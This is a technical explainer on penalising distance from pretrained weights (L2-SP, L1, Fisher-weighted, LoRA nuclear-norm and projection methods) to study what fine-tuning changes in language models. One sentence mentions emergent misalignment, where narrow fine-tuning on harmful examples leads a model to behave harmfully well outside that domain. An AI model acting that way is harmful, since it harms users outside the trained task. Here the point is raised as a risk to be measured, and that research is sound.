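# Penalising distance from the original weights to study what fine-tuning changes in a model

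## The idea of constraining the update and studying what still changes

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a long first stage called pretraining, usually to give it a narrower skill or a particular manner of answering. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a much smaller set of examples. This shifts a great many weights slightly, and the difference between the old and new values is a list with one number for every weight in the model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) remark in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such differences "are not generally interpretable" as they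 stand.

Changing the training can make the difference between the original and fine-tuned models easier to interpret. The experimenter adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their original values, then examines how the weights still change.

### The update, and what one can hope to read in it

The update is Δ = θ − θ0, where θ0 denotes the starting weights and θ the weights at the end of fine-tuning. Hewitt and Ma give an example in *Finetuning*, a set of lecture notes for a course at Columbia University. A developer has a dataset of questions about where universities are, each paired with its answer, such as "Where is the University of Pennsylvania?" and "Philadelphia". Training lowers the task loss, here the average of −log pθ(y | x), where pθ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. A network with random starting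 weights can usually reach a loss near zero on such data too. But when asked about Pennsylvania State University, which is not in the dataset, it might well output "Philadelphia" because the names are alike, whereas the pretrained model's training text probably included the right answer, State College. Hewitt and Ma conclude that fine-tuning mainly adjusts things like the format of the response and leaves the stored information alone, though they offer this as an intuition and report no measurements. If so, the task requires rather little, since the model only has to learn to give the city and stop when asked questions of this type.

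Developers often restrict the form of Δ to save memory and computation. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, these are a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns requires training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change but not the size of the change, so the update can still be large.

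People who study Δ usually hope to learn something about the model's "internal cognition", a phrase too loose to test. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, has more definite terms. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activations that tracks some property of the input, such as whether the text is a question about a place. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subnetwork of the model's components that is responsible for a specific behaviour. Features and circuits both depend on weights, and researchers can test even a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) knock out one weight, record the inputs on which the model's predictions change, have a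 language model write a short description of those inputs, and check the description on held-out text. Even in models with mostly zero weights, which are built to be readable, only 12 to 31% of the weights had a single description that passed.

In these terms, a claim about what fine-tuning did to the model's cognition might be that restoring these particular weights to their θ0 values makes the model answer questions about universities in full sentences again, without changing the rest of its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can test whether this is true.

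### The objective and the reason for it

The penalised fine-tune minimises

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ0),

where D is a measure of distance, most simply the sum of the squared differences between each weight and its starting value, and λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. At a very large λ nothing moves and the model learns nothing. In between, a movement has to pay for itself in lower task loss. Take a weight that has no bearing on the university questions. Moving it raises the second term and leaves the first where it was, so at the optimum the weight sits at its starting value. The choice of D also affects whether the surviving movement is thin and widespread or concentrated in a few places.

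The argument assumes that ordinary fine-tuning moves weights unnecessarily. One possible cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Liu points out in *Fine-tuning with sparse updates?*, a blog post from January 2026, that adaptive optimisers may move a layer even when its gradients are very small. Adam, the most common of them, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a weakly relevant weight can take steps of ordinary length. Ranking layers by how far they moved therefore partly measures the effect of the optimiser.

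There is also direct evidence from language models, some of it from a task close to the university example. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama models on factual questions about places, without any penalty. They then ranked the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by rate of change and restored the most-changed ones to their pretrained values, a few percent at a time. The top 1% of parameters accounted for about 71% of the total change, and the top 20% for about 92%. In the models trained on 1,920 examples, restoring the top 20% raised accuracy on the trained topics by 1.2 to 9.9 percentage points for all five versions of the training data. Restoring 60%, which leaves little more than 1% of the change in place, brought accuracy below 2% for all five.

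The finding that up to 90% of updates do not contribute refers to a share of the total change in the weights, so it does not mean that 90% of the weights could have been left unchanged. The result is also evidence against judging a change's importance by its size, because the largest changes were dispensable or harmful, while many of the small ones were necessary.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) had earlier reported another kind of redundancy. Its experiments deleted random entries of the update and scaled up the rest. Removing 90% of the entries, and in some cases 99%, caused no significant loss of performance, and larger models tolerated more deletion. Because the entries were chosen at random rather than for being unused, the information must be repeated across the update, so that many different subsets of it are enough. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement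 Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) similarly reasons from its own pruning that if accuracy survives the removal of much of the net change, a substantial part of that change was superfluous. All these experiments pruned the update at random or after ordinary training, and none used a distance penalty. They support the premise of the method but do not show how well it works.

### The least sufficient change and the actual change

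Penalising distance from the original weights is a direct way to study the smallest change to the model that would suffice for the behaviour. It less directly shows what ordinary fine-tuning did to the model, which is a separate question that is easily confused with the first.

Even there, the answer depends on how the experimenter defines "suffice" and "least". "Suffice" needs a threshold, such as giving the bare and correct city for 95% of held-out universities, and the experimenter raises λ until the model no longer meets it. "Least" is relative to the distance D, and training may find a small change that isn't the smallest. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) also notes that a penalty gives a weaker assurance than a hard limit on distance.

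Lin and colleagues come closest to posing the first question on full language models, though they use masks instead of a distance penalty. They write the weights as W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW, where ΔW is the update and M is a grid of zeros and ones that keeps or blocks each entry of the update. They then train to find the sparsest M that keeps the task loss under a fixed limit. In one of their tasks, the model learns to answer "I don't know" to every instruction. Wherever M is zero, the weights are exactly those of the base model, so the surviving part of the update is necessary "by construction", because removing it restores the base model.

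However, that necessity is a property of the model they constructed. Lin and colleagues stress that an ordinary fine-tuned model may carry the same behaviour along several redundant pathways. When they trained the update together with the mask, they reached 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity they got by masking alone, so a more compact solution existed than any they could extract from the ordinary update. This suggests, but does not prove, that the smallest sufficient change is not simply a part of the ordinary change.

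*RL's Razor*, a paper on why some kinds of training cause less forgetting than others, gives a more general reason not to assume that an unpenalised run lands near the solution a penalised run finds. Many solutions fit a new task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can end up arbitrarily far from the base model in its output distribution, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends towards the nearest solutions.

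Suppose a penalised version of the university fine-tune changes only a few middle layers. The experimenter can conclude that changing those layers is enough to produce bare city names, but not that the developer's ordinary model produces them in the same way. Ordinary training might instead have changed the last layers so that any token after the city's name becomes unlikely. An auditor who receives a model that someone else has fine-tuned needs to know what actually changed in that model. If the training data are available, a penalised rerun can supply a hypothesis to check against it. The restoration experiments of Ye and colleagues address the actual change, because they begin from the weights that ordinary training produced. Goel and colleagues also address it, by training an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own modifications in words.

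The distinction also matters for the old debate over whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or only modulates existing ones. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks rarely altered the models' underlying capabilities. That finding is about what fine-tuning actually changed, whereas a penalised run could at most show that modulation would have been enough.

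### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

D can also be a functional penalty, which measures how far the model's outputs or internal activations have moved instead of its weights. For language models the usual choice is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], where p is the original model's distribution, q is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the original model opens its reply with a full sentence 90% of the time and with just the city's name 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does the reverse, the divergence over those two options is about 1.76 with natural logarithms. The experimenter averages the divergence over some reference text and adds it to the task loss in place of the weight distance.

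A network's weights can move far from their original values while its function stays identical. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives the simple example of shuffling the filters within one layer of an image network and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured both weight distance and function distance while training a small image classifier. The two distances from the initial network rose together, which gives some support for using a weight penalty, but the ratio between them changed during training. For most of training, the weight and function distances between successive epochs (passes through the data) were negatively correlated. Their network started from random weights, so the results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

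Both penalties have drawbacks for interpretation. A KL penalty on general prose preserves the model's behaviour on that prose but lets the weights change in any way that keeps it the same, and the resulting Δ may be as hard to interpret as before. A weight-distance penalty keeps Δ small but does not guarantee that behaviour elsewhere is preserved. The university model might start answering every question in one or two words, even when asked for a history essay. Such spillover can be far more serious, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain leads to harmful behaviour well outside it. The choice of reference text also matters, because a KL penalty on the university questions themselves would resist the change the developer wants. Hewitt and Ma mention a model pretrained mostly on English and then fine-tuned to translate into Tamil. Its output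 distribution has to change a great deal, although its pretraining remains useful.

### Where the penalty comes from

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed the penalty in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They designed it for transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network on a new task with limited data, rather than for interpretation. Standard practice at the time was weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights and so pulls them towards zero and away from their pretrained values. Li and colleagues kept the formula but replaced zero with the pretrained values. They noted that statisticians had long shrunk estimates towards chosen targets in this way. They measured accuracy on image classification, and every variant they tried did better than ordinary weight decay. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) used a related penalty in continual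 learning, where one network learns a series of tasks. To prevent forgetting, it penalised changes more heavily for the weights that mattered most to the earlier task.

*Neural Network Optimization Reimagined* (2026) continues that tradition with the same aims, varying the penalty by depth so that deeper layers are penalised more for moving than shallow ones. This may help performance, but it would be a poor way to find out which layers need to change, because the result would partly reflect how strongly each layer was penalised. Hewitt and Ma describe the plain squared-distance penalty as reasonable but little used in practice, and observe that it penalises every parameter equally although some may need to move a lot. Practitioners mostly rely on a small learning rate to keep the model close to its original weights.

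The proposal to use the penalty as an interpretability tool is very recent and has little evidence behind it. Liu explicitly proposes fine-tuning with a penalty that favours sparse updates, then checking which layers still change. In the supporting experiment, on a three-layer toy network, the penalty confined the lasting change to the one layer that needed to change. Liu leaves open whether the method can be scaled up.

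Related work makes the general idea somewhat plausible. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) held most of a model's weights at zero during training and obtained circuits that people can follow, but the model was less capable and the method has so far reached only tens of millions of nonzero weights. On a much smaller scale, a hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned only the scale factors of weight components that already had readable labels. Its author began with 16 components, saw from the labels that 14 concerned foreign languages in general, and switched to the one whose label mentioned only German. Performance improved immediately. Neither project penalises distance from the original weights, nor does the masking work of Lin and colleagues, and Liu's experiment does not involve a language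 model.

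## The penalties and the updates they produce

Ordinary weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the task loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of that term is λθ, so every step pulls every weight towards zero, including weights that have no bearing on the new task. The penalty of Li and colleagues, known as L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), measures from the starting weights instead:

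(λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² = (λ/2) Σ δ_i²

The pull on weight i is now λδ_i, where δ_i is that weight's entry in the update Δ. The pull is zero when fine-tuning begins and grows in proportion to how far the weight has moved.

Li and colleagues apply this penalty to all the layers that the pretrained and fine-tuned networks share. An image classifier with a new set of classes needs a new final layer. That layer has no pretrained values, so they give it ordinary weight decay with a separate strength. A language model that keeps its vocabulary doesn't need this exception.

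The starting weights matter as well as the reference point. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by Grachten and Chacón, who used the same formula but started from random weights and let the penalty pull the network towards the pretrained ones. A convex loss has a single valley, so both starting points would lead to the same solution. In their deep networks, however, starting from random weights behaved much like training from scratch.

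### Two weights under different penalties

A problem with two weights is enough to show how the penalties differ. Suppose that near θ0 the task loss is

½ Σ h_i(δ_i − d_i)², with d = (1, 0.3) and h = (1, 0.1).

d_i is the movement of weight i that minimises the task loss, and h_i is the curvature, which sets how fast the loss rises as the movement departs from d_i. Without a penalty, training moves the two weights by 1 and 0.3. Leaving the first weight at its starting value would raise the task loss by 0.5, while leaving the second there would raise it by only 0.0045.

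L2-SP adds (λ/2)(δ_1² + δ_2²) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ_i = h_i d_i/(h_i + λ), and with λ = 0.1 the update is about (0.91, 0.15). The penalty reduces the first weight's movement by 9% and the second's by half, but no finite λ would keep either weight at its starting value.

With the L1 penalty, λ(|δ_1| + |δ_2|), each weight moves λ/h_i less than it would without a penalty, or not at all if λ/h_i exceeds the whole unpenalised movement. The first weight moves 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For the second, λ/h_2 is 1, which is more than 0.3, so the update is (0.9, 0). Equivalently, a weight moves only if the slope of the task loss at the start, h_i|d_i|, exceeds λ. The two slopes are 1 and 0.03, and λ is 0.1.

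The two penalties produce different updates because their slopes differ near zero. The slope of the squared (L2) penalty shrinks to zero there, so a weight will move slightly for almost any benefit to the task. The absolute value (L1) has the same slope λ however small the movement is, so a weight moves only if doing so reduces the task loss by more than λ per unit of movement. L1 therefore suits localisation better, because it yields a list of the weights that moved, whereas L2 yields a ranking of every weight. An L0 penalty limits the number of moved weights more directly but is harder to train with.

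Ordinary weight decay does badly on the same problem. If both weights start at 2, it moves them by about (0.73, −0.85). The second weight moves further than the first, and in the direction that raises the task loss, so ranking the weights by movement would put it at the top. A weight with no effect on the task (h_i = 0) would shrink to zero.

The list that L1 produces may leave out weights that could have produced the same improvement on the task. Suppose the task loss depends only on the sum of two movements, as ½(δ_1 + δ_2 − 1)². With λ = 0.1, L2-SP moves each weight by about 0.48. Under L1, any division of a total movement of 0.9 is equally good, and if one weight is even slightly more effective than the other, only that weight moves. Plain gradient steps on an absolute value also jump back and forth across zero without settling on it, so exact zeros require an update rule that stops the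 weight when it reaches its starting value.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that freezes weights in groups, called the group lasso. It sums the unsquared distance of each group:

λ Σ_g s_g ‖θ_g − θ0_g‖

They set the constant s_g to the square root of the group's size to compensate for differences in size between groups. Each of their groups holds all the weights feeding one channel of an image network, so a whole feature detector either stays as it was or becomes free to move. Within a group that moves, the penalty behaves more like L2. If the two weights of the example form one group with s_g = 1, the update is about (0.90, 0.14), and the second weight now moves because it is in the same group as the first. An experimenter could make each attention head or layer of a language model a group to find which of them must change, but would learn nothing from this penalty about single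 weights inside them.

### Weighted distance and the Gaussian prior

All of these penalties charge the same price for moving any weight (or any group, apart from its size). The Fisher-weighted penalty does not:

(λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ0_i)²

F_i, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to weight i. To estimate it, Li and colleagues run the pretrained model on inputs from its original task. For each possible output, they take the derivative of its log-probability with respect to weight i and square it. They then average the squares across inputs and outputs, counting each output in proportion to the probability the model gives it. This requires examples of the old inputs but no correct answers. For a language model, the inputs would be text resembling its pretraining data.

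*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), the paper that introduced elastic weight consolidation, compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffness set by the Fisher information, F. Suppose that in the two-weight example the old task relies heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second, with F = (10, 0.1). The update is then (0.5, 0.27). Movement has shifted towards the second weight, even though changing the first would help the new task much more. This shift is desirable for preventing forgetting, but it makes the update harder to interpret. The update now reflects which weights can be changed to learn the task with the least disturbance to earlier behaviour, so a weight may look unimportant only because the penalty for moving it was large.

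When the task loss is a negative log-likelihood, as it is for a language model, minimising the penalised loss amounts to finding the most probable weights given the data and a prior belief about the weights, as Li and colleagues note. L2-SP corresponds to a Gaussian prior, a bell curve for each weight, centred on its starting value with variance 1/λ. Ordinary weight decay centres the same curve on zero, so the prior doesn't use anything from pretraining. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at the starting value.

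That variance applies when the loss is summed over the training examples. Most code averages the loss instead, which makes the implied variance 1/(nλ) for n examples. With λ = 0.1, the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for 100,000. So enlarging the dataset without changing λ also tightens the assumption about how far the weights should move.

In elastic weight consolidation, the prior comes from the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* approximates what the old data imply about the weights by a Gaussian centred on the old values, with the Fisher information as its precision (the inverse of the variance). The resulting Fisher-weighted penalty also approximates a functional penalty, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. For a small update, this divergence is about ½ ΣΣ F_ij δ_i δ_j, where F is the full Fisher matrix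 and δ_i is the change in weight i. The Fisher-weighted penalty keeps only the terms with i = j and so ignores interactions between weights, which means that two changes that cancel out in the model's output are still penalised in full.

### Hard limits and selective decay

An experimenter can also set a maximum distance and enforce it. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* gives each layer a limit γ. After every optimiser step, which produces some proposed matrix Ŵ, the method applies

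W = W0 + (Ŵ − W0) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W0‖ / γ)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the layer is within its limit, nothing happens. If it has moved to a distance of 2 and the limit is 0.5, the method divides its update by four. This operation is called projection.

The paper's preferred distance is the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of the matrix. The exact projection for this distance would set small entries to zero, as L1 does, but it runs poorly on graphics processors. The method instead scales down any row whose sum exceeds the limit, which keeps the row's entries in proportion and doesn't produce zeros.

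For linear models with convex losses, every penalty strength λ has a matching limit γ that gives the same solution. The same holds in the two-weight example, where a limit of about 0.92 on the total distance again gives (0.91, 0.15). In deep networks, the match depends on training until the penalised loss stops changing. According to the paper's appendix, people rarely do this and instead stop when accuracy levels off. In the paper's penalised runs on a dataset of pet photographs, the training loss either kept falling after accuracy levelled off or settled much later. A penalised model may therefore not reach the solution its λ implies, whereas projection enforces the limit at every step.

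A guaranteed limit isn't necessarily more informative about where the task requires change. In the same experiments, many layers ended up exactly at their limit. The experimenter chose how far those layers could move, so the distance they moved shows only that they would have gone further. Layers that stop short of the limit are more informative.

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, object to L2-SP because it presses on every layer all the time. Their alternative, selective projection decay, checks each layer at each step by computing

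c = −gᵀ(θ − θ0)

where g is the current gradient of the task loss for that layer. The vector −g points in the direction that lowers the loss, and θ − θ0 is the layer's movement so far. If c is positive, the two broadly agree and the method leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, the gradient now points back towards the start, and the method pulls the layer in. The rule comes from treating λ as something to train. The derivative of the loss with respect to λ has the same sign as c, so a negative c means that a stronger pull would have lowered the loss.

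The size of the pull depends on how much further the layer has just moved from its starting weights. If the optimiser takes a layer from distance 1.0 to 1.25, the increase is 20% of the new distance. With λ = 1, the method removes 20% of that distance and returns the layer to 1.0. With λ = 2, it removes 40% and the layer ends at 0.75. The distance can increase even when the current gradient would reduce it, because optimisers such as Adam carry momentum from earlier steps.

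Tian and colleagues measured the total distance that a CLIP image model's weights moved during fine-tuning on clip art, for a range of penalty strengths. Without a penalty, the distance was 0.59. L2-SP reduced it to 0.34 at λ = 0.001, with about one percentage point less accuracy on clip art, and to 0.03 at λ = 0.1, where the model barely learned the task. Selective projection decay reduced it to 0.31 at its strongest setting, with no such loss of accuracy.

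However, the movement that remains under this method has a different meaning. In the two-weight example, small noiseless gradient steps take both weights steadily towards their targets, so c never becomes negative and the method ends at (1, 0.3), the same point as unpenalised training. The method suppresses overshoot and wandering, but not consistent movement that barely helps the task. Its final weights also don't minimise any fixed combination of task loss and distance, because the pull depends on the path that training took. L2-SP and L1 are cruder but better defined for finding the smallest sufficient change.

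### How Adam alters the penalty

With plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the update a little in a separate step each time. The two methods differ with adaptive optimisers, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) showed for ordinary weight decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also treats gradient descent with momentum as an exception.

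*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the two versions for decay towards zero. Centred on the starting weights instead, they become

penalty in the loss: δ ← δ − η(m + λδ)/√v

separate step: δ ← δ − ηm/√v − ηλδ

Here η is the learning rate, m is Adam's running average of a weight's gradient, and v is its running average of the squared gradient. The first line is simplified, because the penalty's gradient also enters m and v, and both lines leave out a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √v. If two weights have both moved by 0.5, and √v is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, then with λ = 0.1 the pull is 0.05η on the first and 5η on the second, a hundred times stronger. The separate step pulls both by 0.05η. AdamW, the version of Adam that uses the separate step, performs better in ordinary training,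 and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for regularising all parameters uniformly.

The uniform pull is not obviously better for interpretation. When the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides the task gradient and the penalty by the same number, √v, so they balance at the same point as in the original objective, which is (0.91, 0.15) in the two-weight example. With a separate step, Adam divides only the task gradient. Training then solves a different problem, in which each weight's penalty strength is λ√v, so weights with small gradients are penalised less. If noise in the gradients keeps √v at about 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, training settles at about (0.91, 0.27), and the weight that matters least makes nearly all the movement it would make without a penalty.

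This applies when training runs long enough to settle. Many fine-tuning runs are too short for that, so the size of the pull per step matters more. The guide gives λ = 0.1 as typical for AdamW in language models. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a separate step at that strength removes one millionth of the displacement, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. A λ that has a large effect when the penalty is part of the loss may therefore have almost none when the pull is applied as a separate step.

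Published results labelled L2-SP can therefore come from different procedures. Tian and colleagues define the penalty as a term in the loss, but their Adam algorithm applies it in a separate step. Their appendix acknowledges a further approximation that slightly reduces the learning rate, and the version it presents as the original also applies the pull towards the original weights outside Adam's division. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* uses Adam throughout but acknowledges that combining it with projection is heuristic, because it is unclear which distance the projection should minimise when Adam has rescaled the steps.

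### Low-rank updates

In LoRA, weight decay pulls the model towards the original weights θ0, because it acts on the two thin matrices A and B, and shrinking them shrinks the update ABᵀ. Ordinary weight decay therefore works as a distance penalty without any change to the code. Tian and colleagues point out that this also saves memory, because a penalty on full fine-tuning has to keep a second copy of the original weights.

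Suppose the update is a single number x, written as a product ab, and the penalty is half the sum of the squares of a and b. To make x = 4, one could choose a = 4 and b = 1, which gives a penalty of 8.5, or a = b = 2, which gives 4. The penalty is always smallest when a and b have equal magnitude, and it then equals |x|. So a squared penalty on the two factors acts as a penalty on the absolute distance from the original weight, rather than the squared distance.

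The same is true of matrices. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value, and the sum of the singular values is the matrix's nuclear norm. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, restate an older result that the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all pairs of factors A and B with product X is the nuclear norm of X. Minimising the task loss plus (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is therefore equivalent to minimising the task loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of the update, among updates of rank at most r, where r is the number of columns in A and B. The nuclear norm penalty removes whole rank-one pieces, as L1 removes individual weights. If the ideal update had singular values 1 and 0.05 and the loss were ½‖X − X_ideal‖², then λ = 0.1 would reduce them to 0.9 and 0.

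The restriction to rank r no longer matters when r is large enough. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) gives the condition. If full fine-tuning with the nuclear-norm penalty has a best solution of rank r⋆, and r ≥ r⋆, then LoRA can represent that solution.

Whether the condition holds depends on λ. Kim and colleagues applied the nuclear-norm penalty to full updates of the query and value matrices in RoBERTa, a small language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The highest rank among the resulting updates was 749 with no penalty, 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005, 3 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.1. LoRA with r = 8 would satisfy the condition at 0.005 but not at 0.001. (The paper says that from 0.001 upwards the rank is below the usual LoRA ranks of 4, 8 or 16, which its own figure of 107 contradicts.)

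Training might settle in a worse solution even when the best one is within reach. Jang and colleagues rule this out in the linearised regime, where updates are small enough for the output to change almost in proportion to them. Their result applies to a very slightly perturbed loss and requires r(r + 1)/2 > KN, where r is the rank, N is the number of training examples and K is the number of outputs. For a yes-or-no task with 100 examples, a rank of 14 is enough. For a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the same number of examples requires a rank above 3,100, which is too high for LoRA, a method meant to keep the rank low.

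Kim and colleagues drop the linear assumption and prove a weaker result. Under assumptions about the loss's curvature, training ends either at the best solution or at one with conspicuously high rank and large size, so an experimenter can at least recognise a failed run from its singular values. In their sentiment task with r = 8, starting from a zero update led to a small, low-rank solution, and only a large random start led to a large, high-rank one.

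Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, show that a larger rank can exclude the bad solutions altogether. If α and β are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss along low-rank directions, their condition is equivalent to r/r⋆ > (β/α − 1)². Kim and colleagues estimated β/α at about 8 for the worst matrix at rank 8, which would require r to be about 49 times r⋆, and their estimates of the ratio grew with the rank. The two papers define curvature a little differently, so the comparison is rough. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and the successful run at rank 8 suggests that a smaller rank can work in practice.

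A low-rank update localises a change to a few directions in a layer's input and output, rather than to a few weights as a sparse update does. A rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can alter all 16.8 million entries, but it responds to only one direction in the input and shifts the output along only one direction.

### The same function at a different distance

All of these distances depend to some degree on how the network is written. A ReLU, a common activation function, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the weights of the next layer by ten therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

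The network w_2 · ReLU(w_1 x), with one weight in each layer, computes the same function whether (w_1, w_2) is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), returning x for any positive x. If the task requires it to return 1.2x instead, the smallest change from (1, 1) moves both weights by about 0.095, while the smallest change from (10, 0.1) moves the second weight by 0.02 and the first by about 0.0002. An experimenter who ran L2-SP on each would conclude that the change is spread evenly over the two layers in the first case and is almost entirely in the second layer in the other, though the two models computed the same function before and after fine-tuning. The same λ also penalises the change far less in the second case, where the squared distance is about 45 times smaller.

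Transformers have similar freedom. In standard attention, the scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by ten and dividing the other by ten doesn't change the scores. L1 also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the space between two matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and adjusting both to match, may turn an update to a few weights into an update to all of them. Rotation doesn't change the squared distance or the nuclear norm.

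Some variants, such as the Fisher-weighted penalty, reduce the problem of scale. If a weight is rescaled to be ten times larger, the output becomes ten times less sensitive to each unit of its movement, so F_i falls by a factor of 100. The squared movement needed for the same functional change rises by a factor of 100, so the product of the two stays the same. The penalty can still change under rotation, because it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

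Dividing each layer's distance by the size of its original weights also helps, as long as the rescaling applies to whole layers. The theorem behind *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* uses this ratio, so its bound on test error is the same before and after rescaling. Rescaling does affect the paper's algorithm, because it gives all pretrained layers the same absolute limit. In selective projection decay, rescaling changes neither the test c nor the proportion by which the method shrinks a layer's update, but it does change the Adam steps in between.

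LoRA adds another ambiguity because many pairs of factors have the same product. Zhang and colleagues prove that with weight decay the factors are balanced (AᵀA = BᵀB) wherever training converges, and the nuclear norm depends only on the product. This removes the ambiguity within the update but not the ambiguity in the weights it modifies. Only a functional penalty, such as the KL divergence, is independent of how the network is parameterised.

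A pretrained model has one particular set of weights, so a weight-distance penalty always has a definite solution. But its ranking of layers may partly reflect the weight scales left by pretraining. One way to check is to rescale a few pairs of layers in the original model, repeat the penalised run, and see whether the same layers move.

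## Why a small update mostly reuses what the model already has

Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If a penalty keeps the update small enough for this to apply to a network, fine-tuning becomes a linear problem with an exact solution, which one can compute from the original model and the training data alone.

### The linearised regime

Take a single number as the model's output, such as how strongly it favours the bare city name over a full sentence when answering a university question. Write f(x; θ) for that output on input x. Near the starting weights,

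f(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + J(x)Δ

J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Each entry is the rate at which the output rises as one weight increases. J(x)Δ is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the change in its weight. The linearised regime is the range of updates for which this sum is a good approximation of the change in the output.

The linear approximation ignores how moving one weight changes the effect of moving another. In the earlier example of w_2 · ReLU(w_1 x) with both weights starting at 1, increasing each weight by 0.095 raised the output for x = 1 to 1.2, and the approximation gives 1.19. Raising the output to 3 requires increasing each weight by 0.73, and the approximation then gives only 2.46.

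Now suppose there are n training examples. Let J be the matrix whose rows are their gradients, and let r list the change in output that each example requires. With squared error and an L2 penalty, the objective is

½‖r − JΔ‖² + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

Setting its derivative to zero gives λΔ = Jᵀ(r − JΔ). The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, so the update must be one too: Δ = Jᵀa, for some list a of n coefficients. Substituting this gives a = (JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

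Δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r

On any input x, whether or not it was in the training data, the output changes by

J(x)Δ = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹r

Here k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is the tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights. The matrix K = JJᵀ contains the kernel's values for every pair of training examples, and k(x, X) contains its values for x paired with each training example.

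The rightmost factor, r, is the correction each example needs. Multiplying by (K + λI)⁻¹ turns these corrections into the coefficients a. This step accounts for overlap, since training on one of two similar examples also corrects the other, and a larger λ generally makes the coefficients smaller. Finally, k(x, X) weights the coefficients by the similarity of x to each example, which gives the change in output at x. If x has a kernel value of zero with every example, its output stays the same. k(x, X) also determines the spillover onto prompts unrelated to the task.

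Suppose two university questions have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and λ = 0.1. If both outputs should rise by 1, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, and both outputs rise by 0.95. If the first should rise by 1 and the second should fall by 1, the coefficients are 5 and −5. The outputs then move only 0.5 each in the intended directions, although the squared length of the update is more than five times as large as in the first case. Separating the outputs takes a larger update than moving them together because the original model responds to the two questions in almost the same way.

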